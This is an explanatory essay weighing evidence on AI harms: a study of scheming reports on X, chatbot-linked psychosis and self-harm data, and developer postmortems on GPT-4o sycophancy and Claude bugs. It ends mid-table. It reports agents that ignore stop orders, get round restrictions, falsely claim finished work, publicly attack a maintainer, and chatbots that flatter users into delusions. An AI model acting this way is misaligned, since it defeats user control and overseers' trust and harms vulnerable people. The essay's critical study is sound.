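Li and colleagues planned to treat computer code as a separate kind of AI output, but dropped the idea because only three of their 499 incidents involved code. That low number would surprise anyone who follows programmers on social media. Coding agents have become much more common since the team collected its data, but news outlets rarely report it when a programmer loses an afternoon's work.

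In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for *scheming* in places where programmers complain. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI system's users or developers don't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which might be covert or against the user's wishes but not both.

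They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the rest, including any text in the screenshots, and scored them.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
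|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Judged credible | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The figure of 183,420 counts posts, not cases of scheming, though newspapers sometimes quote the largest number available. The researchers instructed the first model to let doubtful posts through, and the second model rejected more than 99% of the posts it received.

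The score, from 0 to 9, measured the strength of the evidence for scheming-related behaviour. Ordinary errors and jokes were supposed to score 0 or 1, and posts without a transcript 0, though at least one incident without a transcript was still included. A post needed at least 5 to count as credible. A 5 required clear evidence of behaviour for which an innocent explanation was less plausible, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour could be minor, or the post could raise "some credibility concerns".

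Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The total therefore depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. A minimum score of 6 would have reduced it to 182, and a minimum of 7 to 30.

### How reliable the scoring was

To check the scoring, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70. The researchers then had nine language models score the same posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' joint scores, with a kappa of 0.77.

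This doesn't mean that Claude is a better judge than the experts. The joint score was usually the average of two people's scores, and an average is easier to agree with than one person's score because individual quirks partly cancel out. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best on these 52 posts, so its result on them is probably a little too high. They had picked the posts by hand, to include both examples of the behaviours they wanted and posts without any.

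A more serious problem is that genuine incidents were very rare among the posts Claude scored. If it wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to two in every thousand of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 incidents, or 41%, would be false. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and Claude had rejected every one, the rule of three would only exclude error rates above about 6%.

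The real error rate could be much lower, because the researchers told Claude, when unsure, to choose the lower of two scores and to assume an ordinary mistake. Claude may also have rejected genuine incidents. Checking a random hundred of the 895 posts by hand would have shown more directly how many were false.

Fakes are harder to deal with. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to chatbot conversations reliable because the user can't edit them, but anyone can doctor a screenshot. They told Claude to reject promotions, scams, memes and jokes, which are the most likely sources of fakes, and to judge whether the evidence was plausible. These instructions should catch careless fakes, but a good forgery is made to look plausible, and the researchers looked into the background of only some incidents. They acknowledge that some of the 698 incidents may be fake, and compare their collection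 with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients can report side effects even though nobody can confirm every report.

The researchers also had to avoid counting the same event more than once. One story, about an agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 credible posts. The researchers merged posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and checked the larger groups by hand.

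The researchers counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, although their own notes describe one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up to a deleted codebase. The database deletion also matches one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such mistakes hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the researchers dated incidents by when people posted about them, which isn't always when they happened.

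### Interpreting the 4.9-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. They compared this growth with two measures of how much people were talking about the subject. The number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. The researchers' statistical tests make it very unlikely that the difference in growth was due to chance.

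The comparison is good evidence that people were not simply complaining more about AI in general. It is much less useful for deciding whether AI systems had become more likely to misbehave, because neither measure tracks how much people were using agents.

The researchers' figures could arise without any change in how often agents misbehave. Suppose a tenth of the screened posts in the first month were about agents, and all the credible incidents came from that tenth. If agent use then grew 4.9-fold, with the same failure rate and reporting habits, incidents would also grow 4.9-fold, and screened posts about agents would rise from about 3,100 to 15,300. For the total to reach 53,449, the other 28,000 posts would need to grow by 36%, which isn't far from the 27% growth in negative posts about AI.

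Agent use may not have grown that fast. Trout and colleagues estimate that use of the most advanced AI grew by about 350% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace it would grow about 1.65-fold in four months, roughly the time between the middle of the first month and the middle of the last. That would leave a threefold rise in incidents to explain. But their estimate relies heavily on ordinary chatbot use, and agents were probably spreading faster. OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework in the email story, came out only in November 2025, so its users can't have contributed to the first month's count. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then released new agents or models over the winter.

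If reporting habits stayed the same and agent use grew tenfold, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean that agents were misbehaving about half as often per use. If use only doubled, they would have been misbehaving about two and a half times as often.

Reporting habits may well have changed too. The share of screened posts that Claude judged credible rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which could mean that users posted better evidence while the AI systems behaved the same. A coding agent leaves a log and often some visible damage that its user can photograph, whereas someone who vaguely suspects that a chatbot lied to them has nothing similar to show.

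Famous cases probably also encouraged people to post. The email story and one about an agent that publicly attacked a programmer both broke during the final month. Merging the posts about each famous case keeps that case from inflating the count, but it doesn't correct for users who read about the case and then decided to post about their own agent.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents, more capable models and changes in reporting could all explain the rise. They say their method can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme. To do that, they would need the number of agent sessions each month, which only the developers have. A rougher check would be to count all X posts with a screenshot of an agent at work, including those from satisfied users. If these also rose about fivefold, wider use would be the obvious explanation.

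### Lessons from a chimp

In the 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to chimpanzees told memorable stories about their pupils. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. This is hard to interpret without a list of the other pairs of signs she made, including the ones that meant nothing. Herbert Terrace and his colleagues later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of his signing imitated or responded to his teachers' own signs.

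Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming risks repeating these mistakes. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They also object that some experiments put models in situations that encourage bad behaviour. Such experiments can show that a model is capable of deception, but readers may take them as evidence that it tends to deceive.

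Shaffer Shane and colleagues present their study partly as a reply. They accept that laboratory tests have these weaknesses, and add that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Reports from real use avoid several of these problems. The people who posted on X were mostly trying to get work done, and the scoring instructions excluded cases where users had deliberately provoked the behaviour. In the reports, agents carried on after their users told them to stop, got around restrictions and claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. The reports make it hard to argue that agents behave this way only in contrived experiments.

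The best-documented case is the only one that scored 8. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Other people could read the post, the volunteer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. Few of the other incidents have this much independent evidence.

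Many of these reports depend on what the AI system wrote when its user confronted it. One system "admitted" to inventing test results to sound authoritative. It may have been obvious that the results were false, but the stated motive is as doubtful as the one in the PocketOS agent's confession, particularly if an angry user had already suggested it. The researchers themselves say that misunderstood instructions could explain many of the most damaging cases, such as deleted databases, just as well as scheming could.

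The reply is also less successful against the complaint about anecdotes. A collection of 698 cases is better evidence than a single case because it shows that many users have had similar trouble with several companies' products. But it still leaves out the sessions in which an agent could have deceived its user and didn't, which are the equivalent of Washoe's other signs.

Users can't report a deception they haven't noticed, which limits what their reports can show about covert behaviour. The researchers found no clear case of a model giving a false account of its own reasoning, and suggest that users would find this hard to spot. They also found no case of a model deliberately doing badly on a test or pretending to share its developers' aims, which they attribute to these behaviours arising in testing and training. The collection can include only deceptions that failed or that the system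 later revealed, and these may be the clumsiest.

Reports can still suggest explanations for experiments to test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed that coding agents often released code to the public version of a website or app after their users had forbidden it. They suggest that training agents to write code may have given them something like a goal of releasing it. A laboratory could test this by repeatedly giving the same agent an equally clear prohibition in coding tasks and in other work, and counting how often it disobeyed in each. If it disobeyed equally often in both, the agent would probably just be bad at following instructions.

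## Chatbots, delusions and self-harm: case reports against population data

Reddit users described delusions linked to chatbots before anyone tried to count cases. Doctors, a developer and a blogger have since produced figures, so this is one of the few AI safety concerns where we can compare anecdotes with measurements.

In 2023, before most of the stories appeared, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested that chatbots might worsen *delusions* (fixed false beliefs) in people prone to *psychosis* (losing touch with reality). According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, chatbot users and especially their relatives then began writing to him about such cases. He called for research, starting with case reports from clinics.

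The story reached a wide audience in May 2025, when *Rolling Stone* wrote about a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". According to Mind Matters, a 27-year-old teacher had posted that her partner thought ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe", and others replied with similar stories about people they loved. Tangermann wrote in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* that ChatGPT might be driving "countless" users into psychosis, but nobody had counted the cases. A thread with that title was also unlikely to attract people whose partners used ChatGPT without such problems.

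Five users later told their own stories to CBS News. One of them, Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, went to the beach to meet a date who turned out to be a character ChatGPT had invented. The five belong to an online support group. That group and another for friends and relatives have more than 300 members combined, so the total isn't a count of cases.

More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *New York Times* about patients' problems with chatbots, and their experiences were overwhelmingly negative, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

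### What the press reported and left out

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. The search covered articles published since November 2022, but all the included articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers screened only the first 100 Google News results for each search, which may have favoured recent coverage. The review therefore describes a few months of intense reporting and misses the first wave of stories about spiritual delusions.

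Of the 61 articles whose outcome the researchers could classify, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers counted articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. We can't infer from these figures what share of the 36 cases ended in suicide, let alone what share of troubled users died.

Lawsuits probably explain much of the emphasis on deaths. Among the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives journalists named people, documents and often chat transcripts, whereas someone who recovers after a few weeks may never contact a lawyer. OpenAI has since reported that a court combined several mental-health cases into one proceeding in California and that lawyers plan to file more. The new filings will bring more stories, whether or not more people are being harmed.

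The articles also left out much of what a doctor would want to know. The person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown in 38 of the 71, and only 4 mentioned any alternative explanation. About half of the classified articles didn't say how long the person had been using the chatbot. Without this information, a reader can't tell a healthy person who became ill from someone who was already ill and happened to be using ChatGPT.

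The evidence for what the chatbots wrote was better. Of the 61 classified articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one on a police or medical report. A log is much stronger evidence than a relative's memory of a conversation, although the family or its lawyers may have chosen which parts to release.

### What a clinical case report adds

A psychiatrist can examine the patient, ask about drugs and previous illness, and follow what happens next. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study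 it.

He had also talked at length with ChatGPT, and he gave his doctors a transcript, which confirms that the chatbot encouraged his beliefs. It told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug that the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he declined it. But ChatGPT also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, which is sensible advice that a dramatic retelling might have left out.

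Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. He improved after the hospital restricted his use of ChatGPT, but he had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started sleeping and, for a time, taken the antipsychotic. We can't tell which of these changes helped him recover. The doctors also saw only one conversation, and he might have asked for a flattering style in another.

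An earlier case offers a closer test of whether the chatbot caused the psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes it as the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with AI. The patient recovered, then relapsed after returning to the chatbot. This resembles a drug reaction that recurs when a patient takes the drug again, a pattern to which the FDA gives extra weight. But she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse by itself.

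Larger collections of transcripts make the proposed mechanism more believable. Augustin and colleagues cite a study of 391,562 messages from 19 users' delusional conversations. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were *sycophantic*, meaning they flattered the user or agreed too readily. A second study, of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, identified sycophantic agreement as the main way the chatbot could distort a user's view of reality. To find out whether sycophancy makes people ill, researchers would also have to measure it in the long conversations of people who stayed well.

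Augustin and colleagues propose that chatbots create an "amplification spiral" by copying a user's language, tailoring content to the user's ideas and agreeing with those ideas. Friends eventually get tired or object, but a chatbot can go on elaborating a delusion indefinitely. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, likewise concludes that the evidence so far can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

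Case reports are even less useful for estimating frequency. Doctors publish cases because they are new or instructive, and a report of one patient doesn't show whether the hospital has since seen fifty similar patients or none.

### Two searches of hospital records

Østergaard's group looked for more cases in the records of 53,974 patients who had used psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 patients might have come to harm from using a chatbot. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Another 6 cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 5 involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example as company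 or to talk through problems.

Aarhus University's *New research* presents the results as support for the hypothesis that chatbots can seriously harm people with mental illness. The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, but the researchers warn against treating this as a rate. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note recording only that a patient "talked to an AI". On the other hand, the researchers' definition of possible harm included delusions about a chatbot, and some of those patients might have had similar delusions about television in an earlier decade.

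The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose during the study. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". If he is right on both points, the records understate the number of cases and exaggerate how fast it grew.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the American study began when staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI and wanted to find out how common these were. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December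 2022 and April 2026.

The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes to see how AI was involved. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, and called these cases AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes. The AI psychosis group made up 0.013% of all the patients, or about 1 in 7,700.

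Bergson and colleagues then classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. In 18 it was an *amplifier*, which worsens symptoms that a person already has. In 6 it was the *object* of the delusion. It was a *catalyst* in only 3, bringing on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. No case fitted the fourth category, *coauthor*, in which the chatbot develops a harmful narrative with the user. One case fitted none of the four.

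The press had been right, though, to worry about people with no known psychosis. Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had AI-related delusions but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot could therefore amplify symptoms that no doctor had yet diagnosed. The difference may also arise because doctors ask new patients more questions, and so learn about chatbot use that they would miss in someone they had treated for years.

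The study provides weaker evidence against any particular chatbot. The notes in 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy. But 57% of the study period also came after that release, so if cases had occurred at a constant rate, we would expect 16 of the 28 to fall after it. The number of ChatGPT users also multiplied during those years, and doctors became more alert to the problem. Either change could account for the other eight cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

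### OpenAI's figures and a survey of acquaintances

Most people in distress don't go to a psychiatric hospital, but some of them write to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

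These are estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts in any given week, with or without a chatbot, and ChatGPT has so many users that a large number of them must be among these people.

The signs may also be false alarms, which OpenAI acknowledges by comparing its detection system to a test for a rare disease. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has psychosis or mania in a given week. Among 10 million users, that is 1,000 people. If the system finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 6,000 people, it flags about 6,900 in total. That is 0.07% of users, which matches OpenAI's estimate, but only 13% of those flagged would be genuine cases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the system's error rates, so the true figure could be well below 0.07%, or above it if the system misses many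 cases.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who used the example of police brutality, tried to count cases without relying on hospitals or OpenAI. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he surveyed readers without telling them the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed these groups included about 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 in total. That gives about 1 case per 8,100 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

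He checked the method by asking how many of the same people were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers came close to the known rates, which suggests 150 was a reasonable guess. But people know their friends' names much better than their friends' delusions, so the check can't show how many cases respondents missed or misjudged.

Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions and judged that 6 of them weren't psychosis. Of the other 60 people, 19 had been psychotic before using AI, 19 had other major risk factors, and 16 had acquired strange ideas without becoming clearly psychotic. Only 6 seemed to have gone from no known risk to full psychosis, and he used them to estimate a stricter rate of 1 in 100,000. With so few cases, the true share of people in this last group could easily be anywhere from 5% to 20%. He also counted a person as having no risk factors if the respondent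 didn't mention any, so his estimate, like the newspaper stories, may miss risk factors that went unreported.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counted | Among whom | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Possible harm of any psychiatric kind from chatbot use | Psychiatric patients | 2 years 9 months | 0.07% |
| Vanderbilt records | Psychosis apparently worsened by chatbot use | People receiving mental health care | 3 years 4 months | 0.013% |
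| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.07% |
| Alexander's survey | AI psychosis that an acquaintance noticed | Respondents and people close to them | About 1 year | 0.012% |

A man with bipolar disorder might become manic, spend a week telling ChatGPT about his divine mission and recover at home. OpenAI's system might count him for that week, even if the chatbot told him to see a doctor. A hospital study would count him only if he went to hospital and somebody asked about chatbots and recorded the answer. Alexander's survey would include him if one of his friends read the blog, had noticed his condition and had connected it with ChatGPT.

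The similarity between some of the results is a coincidence. The Danish study's 0.07% is for psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% is for users in general in a single week. Counting only delusions would lower the Danish figure to 0.02%. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But a share of messages can't confirm a share of patients. If people in crisis wrote twice as many messages, the share of messages would roughly double, while the share of patients might not change.

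None of the four sources compared how often psychosis develops or worsens in people who use chatbots and in similar people who don't. That comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether chatbots cause or worsen it. To make it, researchers would have to ask a large group of people about their chatbot use before any of them became ill.

### The self-harm estimate

Even if nobody knows how much harm chatbots cause, it may be possible to tell whether the situation is improving. Mengesha and colleagues attempted this for self-harm by comparing 2024 with 2025. They treated all conversations in which an American user sought support as the exposure, and those in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, as the harm.

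The first step was to estimate how many Americans used chatbots each week. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, of whom about 18% were American, and it received about three-quarters of the web traffic to chatbots. This gives 140 × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million American users of all chatbots. By December 2025 the equivalent figure was 243 million.

The researchers then applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every week of both years and estimated that people sought support in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

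Finally, they estimated from OpenAI's test results how often ChatGPT's default model answered badly. They used 60% through July 2025, 20% for August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it. They applied these rates to each month's conversations to get the totals below.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
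| Answered badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Share answered badly | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

So the average conversation became safer, but there were 1.6 million more bad answers.

Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four classes. A problem is *escalating* if both exposure and harm per exposure are growing, and *receding* if both are shrinking. It is *mitigating* if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is shrinking, and *concentrating* if exposure is shrinking but harm per exposure is growing. The self-harm estimate falls into the mitigating class. When they allowed for rough uncertainties in the four totals, they gave that class a weight of 59%, with 10% for escalating and 32% for no reliable classification.

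The annual totals also don't show a sharp reversal, a weakness of the method that Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. If their inputs are right, the number of badly answered conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December 2025.

### How far the estimate depends on OpenAI

The estimate uses many uncertain numbers, but most of them hardly affect the fall from 60% to 33%. An error in the American share of users, for example, would change the number of conversations and the number of bad answers in the same proportion. If people had been half as likely to seek this kind of support in 2024 as OpenAI found in October 2025, there would have been 2 million conversations and 1.2 million bad answers that year. Bad answers would then have grown 3.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold, but their share would still have fallen from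 60% to 33%.

The fall depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8%, which come from tests on examples that OpenAI says it selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI also says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so the 2.4 million and 4 million are not credible as counts of real conversations. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The fall would remain if ChatGPT improved as much on ordinary conversations as on hard ones.

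OpenAI also defines a bad answer differently from the researchers' question. It checks responses against several safety conditions, so a response could fail even if it discouraged self-harm and did nothing to encourage it.

OpenAI's own results differ on the size of the improvement. Going from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. But when clinicians compared 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. A 52% reduction would bring the rate from 60% to 29%. Across all the mental-health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

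The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved along with ChatGPT, although no comparable figures exist for Gemini, the second most popular. Companion apps such as Character.AI may be quite different, since their makers design them to be engaging and agreeable, and many of their users are teenagers. The table below shows how the result for 2025 changes under less favourable assumptions. The second row uses the clinicians' figure and assumes that ChatGPT didn't improve before October. The third assumes that 35% of conversations took place on other chatbots, and that those chatbots continued to answer 60% of them badly.

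| Assumption | Share answered badly in 2025 | Bad answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 33% | 4.0 million |
| Smaller, later improvement in ChatGPT | 49% | 5.8 million |
| No improvement in other chatbots | 43% | 5.1 million |
| Both | 53% | 6.3 million |

The share still falls in every row, but in the last row it falls only from 60% to 53%, which is too small a change to rely on given the quality of the data. The growth in the total is more certain, because it would have taken a much larger improvement to offset a tripling of use.

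Incident databases offer little independent support, because private conversations rarely pass the filters for inclusion. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three incidents remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. For the AI Incident Database, a language model estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases of harm in 2025, compared with two in 2024. Much of the increase came from two entries. One was about OpenAI's own statement on users with suicidal thoughts, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's figures.

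### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Early stories reported that chatbots sometimes encouraged delusions, and transcripts have since confirmed this. The problem they described was serious enough for hospitals to investigate and for OpenAI to measure. The stories could not show how many users were affected or whether those people would have become ill anyway, and they made deaths and sudden delusions in healthy people look more typical than they probably are.

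Someone who knows only the newspaper stories could easily undertrust chatbots, because *Rolling Stone* had no reason to interview people who were benefiting from them. A lonely person with no history of psychosis might give up conversations that were doing her some good, like the ones in the Danish notes.

The hospital figures can instead make people trust chatbots too much, because a rate of 1 in 7,700 sounds low. That rate is an average over everyone who received mental health care, including people who never used a chatbot, and it leaves out unrecorded cases. The risk could be far higher for a man in the early stages of psychosis who talks to ChatGPT all night. He might also assume that warnings about existing mental illness don't apply to him because he has never had a psychotic episode, but most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis hadn't had one before either.

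OpenAI's figures can lead readers to trust ChatGPT too little or other chatbots too much. Readers will trust ChatGPT too little if they assume it harmed the 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, or if they think it used to answer 60% of ordinary pleas for help badly. The improvement in the tests applies to ChatGPT's default model in late 2025, so a parent who is reassured by it about a teenager's use of a companion app is relying on test results for a different product.

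## When users noticed faults that developers' tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people much more than before. The sycophancy that researchers had found in delusional conversations was now a nuisance in everyday ones. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days and then published a *postmortem*, an account of what went wrong and why nobody caught it earlier. Anthropic has published similar accounts of two periods when users complained about Claude. Postmortems let outsiders compare complaints with a developer's test results from the same weeks, which they can rarely do otherwise.

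### The flattering update to GPT-4o

To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

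Before launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations. In an A/B test, the company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with other people's. The users who had it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than these impressions and launched the new version.

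All users had the update by Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one of them pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the blogger Willison (2025) mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

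The A/B test and the complaints were both evidence from users, but they supported opposite conclusions. This makes sense if people enjoy a flattering answer when they read it and object only after noticing that the chatbot praises everything. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published before the full postmortem, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

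Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose flattery raises the share of answers that get a thumbs-up from 80% to 84%, but encourages something dangerous in 1 conversation in 1,000. Even if every dangerous answer got a thumbs-down, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the A/B test would still show a clear improvement.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and that the new reward signal probably contributed to the problem. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the signal's effect from that of the other changes.

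OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would block a launch over testers' impressions, even if A/B test results looked good. The testers were right about this update, but the postmortem doesn't mention how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that number, it's hard to know how many good updates the new policy will delay.

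### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's problems in the summer of 2025 were much harder to recognise than the GPT-4o fault, which affected everyone at once. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August, but the company couldn't easily distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

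One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug, which began on 25 August, corrupted the output of some models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. It interfered with the step that selects the most likely next words, and affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

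Users could therefore have quite different experiences, depending on the model and the servers that handled their requests. According to Anthropic, the routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but about 30% of people using Claude Code eventually had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both figures can be true because people send many messages. If each message has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, somebody who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so customers there who reported no problems were also giving an accurate account.

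Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program may pass an agent that wrote a garbled line and then repaired it, but a user watching the agent work would see the garbled line and lose time. Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the investigation. In a passage Willison quotes, the company explains that engineers had limited access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When someone described a problem on Reddit without submitting the conversation, Anthropic had no conversation to examine.

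The routing bug got worse on 29 August and complaints increased, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change it had made to its routing. By 9 September it had fixed two bugs. In *Model output quality* (2025), posted on its status page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

Some users instead believed that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save money. The company denied this, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't fully check the denial, but the bugs are enough to explain the drop. Users could see that an answer was bad, but they couldn't tell which server had produced it or why it was bad.

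Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. A programmer quoted by InfoQ was surprised that the company seemed to have no ordinary software test for the compiler fault and planned to rely on more evaluations. The objection is reasonable, because a test of the word-selection step alone might catch an error that Claude would recover from in a longer task.

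### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes; the underlying models had not changed.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Symptoms |
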